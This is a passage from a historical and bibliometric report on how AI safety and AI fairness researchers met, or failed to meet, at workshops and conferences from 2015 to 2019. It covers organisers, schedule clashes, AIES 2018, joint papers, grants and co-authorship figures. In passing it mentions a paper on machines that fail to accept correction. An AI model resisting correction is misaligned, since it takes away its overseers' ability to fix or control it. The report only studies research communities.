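| Smitha Milli | 2 | author in December 2016, organiser in 2017 |
| Cynthia Dwork | 2 | panellist in 2015, speaker in 2017 |
| Gary Marcus | 2 | panellist in 2015, speaker in 2017 |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | 2 | organiser and speaker at People and machines, organiser and panellist in 2017 |
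| D. Sculley | 2 | speaker in December 2016, organiser of the 2018 ethics workshop |
| Roel Dobbe | 2 | speaker at the 2018 ethics workshop, panellist in 2019 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2 | organiser of AI for Social Good, speaker in 2019 |

Hannah Wallach and Rich Caruana each spoke at only one of these events, the 2018 ethics workshop. (Wendell Wallach of Yale, whose name turns up in AI ethics programmes of the same period, is someone else.)

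Nine of the twelve people appear only in 2015–2017, and Dobbe and Bengio appear only in 2018–2019. Sculley, a Google engineer, is the only one with a role in both periods. Weller organised six of the seven events held by the end of 2017 and none of the three held later. A network centred on Weller, with links to the safety community, ran most of the early events, and a largely separate group ran the later ones.

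### Where the fairness community was meeting

The fairness community also had its own workshop, FAT/ML, which met every year from 2014 to 2018, but never at a conference that hosted one of the joint events in the same year.

| Year | FAT/ML | Joint events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | NIPS, Montreal, 12 December | none |
| 2015 | ICML, Lille, July | NIPS, Montreal |
| 2016 | New York, November | ICML, New York, June; NIPS, Barcelona, December |
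| 2017 | Halifax, Canada, August | ICML, Sydney, August; NIPS, Long Beach, December |
| 2018 | Stockholm, 14–15 July | NeurIPS, Montreal, December |

The 2016 and 2017 meetings are the least well documented, and their places and dates are the least certain. If these details are right, the fairness researchers met in Halifax within days of the reliability workshop in Sydney, so few people probably attended both.

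The call from FAT/ML (2018) refers to a "growing community of researchers, practitioners, and policymakers". FAT\* (2018), the community's own conference, expected more than 450 people at New York University in February 2018. A fairness researcher who could afford only one or two trips a year had good reasons to go there.

Conference timetables made matters worse. ICML's tentative schedule for 2016 put the clashing interpretability and reliability workshops in different buildings, one at Microsoft's offices and the other in the Marriott hotel. That December, Aaron Roth spoke on fairness at the law symposium on the same day as a workshop he was co-organising on differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics without exposing individuals). Percy Liang had two workshops to run in different hotels.

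The clash happened again at NIPS 2016 in Barcelona. The workshop book lists an interpretability workshop, with Been Kim again among its organisers, on 9 December, the same day as the second reliability workshop. Some clash was inevitable with dozens of workshops in two days, but this one was serious.

In Stockholm, by contrast, people interested in both goal specification and fairness had to choose between two events on the morning of 14 July. IJCAI (2018), another large AI conference in the city that week, scheduled a workshop on goal specification for learning agents, a topic close to value learning, during the first day of FAT/ML.

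### A conference that put both in one room

At the first AIES, an AI ethics conference held in New Orleans in February 2018, attendees could hear both the papers on value alignment and those on bias and fairness. According to the *Program Guide* (2018), four papers on value alignment ran from 10.15 to 11.15 on the first morning, and four on bias and fairness followed immediately in the same room. The economist Jason Furman chaired both sessions.

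Each session had four ten-minute talks followed by a twenty-minute panel of that session's authors, so the two groups did not share a panel. However, Ryan Carey's paper on machines that fail to accept correction was in the same poster session as all four fairness papers, including one on detecting bias in opaque models that Caruana co-wrote. AIES therefore passes the first and fourth tests, and arguably the second, which no event at NIPS or ICML managed in full.

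Its value alignment session was less about safety than the name suggests. Carey's paper dealt with the safety community's central worry, but the others were about choosing norms, combining preferences with ethical principles, and robots that move politely around people.

The sponsors and programme committee leaned towards long-term safety. The six sponsors included FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The committee included Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna and Shahar Avin of CSER, but not Hardt, Barocas, Friedler or Hannah Wallach. FAT\*, the new fairness conference, opened in New York three weeks later, so it and the new mixed conference competed for the same researchers from the start.

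The pattern continued at AIES 2019 in Honolulu, where the first session was on algorithmic fairness. Anca Dragan, who had spoken on value learning in Barcelona, gave one of the two morning invited talks.

### Who was in the audience

No attendee list is known for any of the ten events, so evidence about their audiences is indirect.

Krakovna put attendance at NIPS 2015 at almost 4,000, nearly double the year before, with several workshops standing room only. A full symposium room would have held about 1,200 people, at most 30% of the conference, while two other symposia competed for the rest. Lawrence wrote in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) that attendees received the symposium warmly, but this does not show which fields they came from.

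Room capacity is the only guide to the size of the workshop audiences. Most of the workshop rooms in Barcelona held up to 300 people, but nobody recorded how full Room 113 was.

Microsoft's *Symposium* page still has a recording of the 2015 near-term panel, but doesn't show how many people have viewed it. Even a high count would not help much in comparing audiences, because people who watched years later could not talk with attendees during the breaks.

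The surviving audience accounts are chiefly by Conn and Krakovna of FLI, the healthcare researcher at the 2015 symposium, and gcr at the law symposium. None of them is known as a fairness researcher. A fairness researcher who disliked Bostrom's talk may not have written about it, so these accounts probably make the audience look friendlier to the safety community than it was.

### Joint work and later money

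Two pieces of joint work are relevant to the fifth test. *Purple Feed*, an AIES 2018 paper on finding news posts that people across the political spectrum agree about, has both Krishna Gummadi and Adrian Weller among its authors. Gummadi had spoken at Weller's law symposium fourteen months earlier, but the two may well have been working together before the symposium. The paper is unrelated to advanced AI, so it counts as cross-community work only if Weller is considered part of the safety community.

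The better example is *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), which Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan wrote with John Miller and Moritz Hardt, co-founder of FAT/ML, and presented at FAT\*. Its subject is one that the reliability calls and the fairness workshops should have shared. People change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, and the organisation making the decision tightens its rule to stay accurate. Milli and colleagues prove that any gain the organisation makes by tightening the rule increases the burden on the people it judges.

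Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone who deserves a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can pay to add up to 50 points, so the bank raises the cutoff to 650. An applicant who deserves exactly 600 must then buy all 50 points. If a point costs $2 for people in one group and $4 for people in another, who perhaps have less access to financial advice, the rule is robust to bought points but unfair, because applicants who deserve 600 pay $100 in the first group and $200 in the second.

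This paper passes the fifth test for the people involved, but the workshops probably had little to do with it. Milli, Dragan and Hardt were all in the same department at Berkeley, which is a simpler explanation for their collaboration than a workshop that Hardt is not known to have attended.

Milli later helped organise Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, a virtual workshop at ICML 2020. Participatory design involves the people affected by a system in building it, which is much closer to the fairness community's concerns than to research on AI off switches. Open Philanthropy gave her $370 for the workshop and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Daniel Dewey, the grant investigator, had co-written the research priorities that followed the Puerto Rico meeting.

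The same funder supported other workshops under the same heading:

| Workshop | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, ICML | 2020 | $370 |
| Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning, ICLR | 2020 | $3,500 |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR | 2021 | $3,000 |
| Technical AI governance, ICML | 2025 | $56,915 and $12,545 |

The Open Philanthropy grant for Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning paid for best-paper awards. According to Open Philanthropy, the next grant was to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety, much the same mix as in Barcelona.

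The 2025 money came in two grants, recorded in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) and *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025). They total $69,460, about ten times the three earlier grants combined, partly because the 2020 workshops were virtual and cheap to run. The stated aim in 2025 was dialogue between machine learning researchers and policy experts, so the funder was still paying for people from different fields to meet, but it did not name the fairness community among them.

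Organisers still use one-day workshops to introduce separate communities to each other. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning (2026)*, held at ICML in Seoul, was for philosophers and machine learning researchers, whose contact its organisers called "sparse and fragmented". They accepted work that had recently appeared in philosophy journals, so philosophers could take part without writing something new. The reliability workshops had not made it this easy for outsiders to take part.

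### Measured collaboration since 2020

Co-authorship is the only part of the question that anyone has measured on a large scale, and only for later years. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers.

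Their headline figure, that 83.1% of ties join people on the same side, needs some unpacking. Among ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every tie that crosses the divide, there are therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of ties that stay on one side is

$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}=83.1\%.$$

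This matches the published total exactly, which suggests that the calculation had only two categories. But just over half of the authors in the network were "mixed", so Roytburg and Miller must either have left those people's ties out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left the ties out, the figure does not cover the people most likely to work across the divide. The divide among the rest is real, since only about half of the ties would stay on one side if they formed at random between groups of this size.

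The other results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled at random. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people write with many others. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can do so, so ethics researchers were less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers.

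None of this bears directly on the events of 2015–2019, because the data start too late and leave out the kind of workshop papers that these events published. Some of the safety keywords, such as "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", date from the chatbot era. A more useful study would compare whom the speakers, organisers and authors from the ten events wrote with in the five years before and after.

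Silva provides some indirect evidence, having used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva checked the labels against a second model and, where the two disagreed, against one author's judgement. The ethics labels agreed closely with Roytburg and Miller's, but Silva's safety class was narrower. Silva openly criticises the safety community, and the paper acknowledges that its definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. That choice has little effect on the growth figures. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which had risen from 318 to 1,213.

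The 2020 figures, the closest available to the period of the events, show about nine ethics papers for every safety paper. If the ratio was similar in 2018, fourteen papers chosen at random would have included no safety paper about a quarter of the time. The Montreal ethics workshop had roughly fourteen known contributions, so the absence of safety papers there could be partly due to chance.
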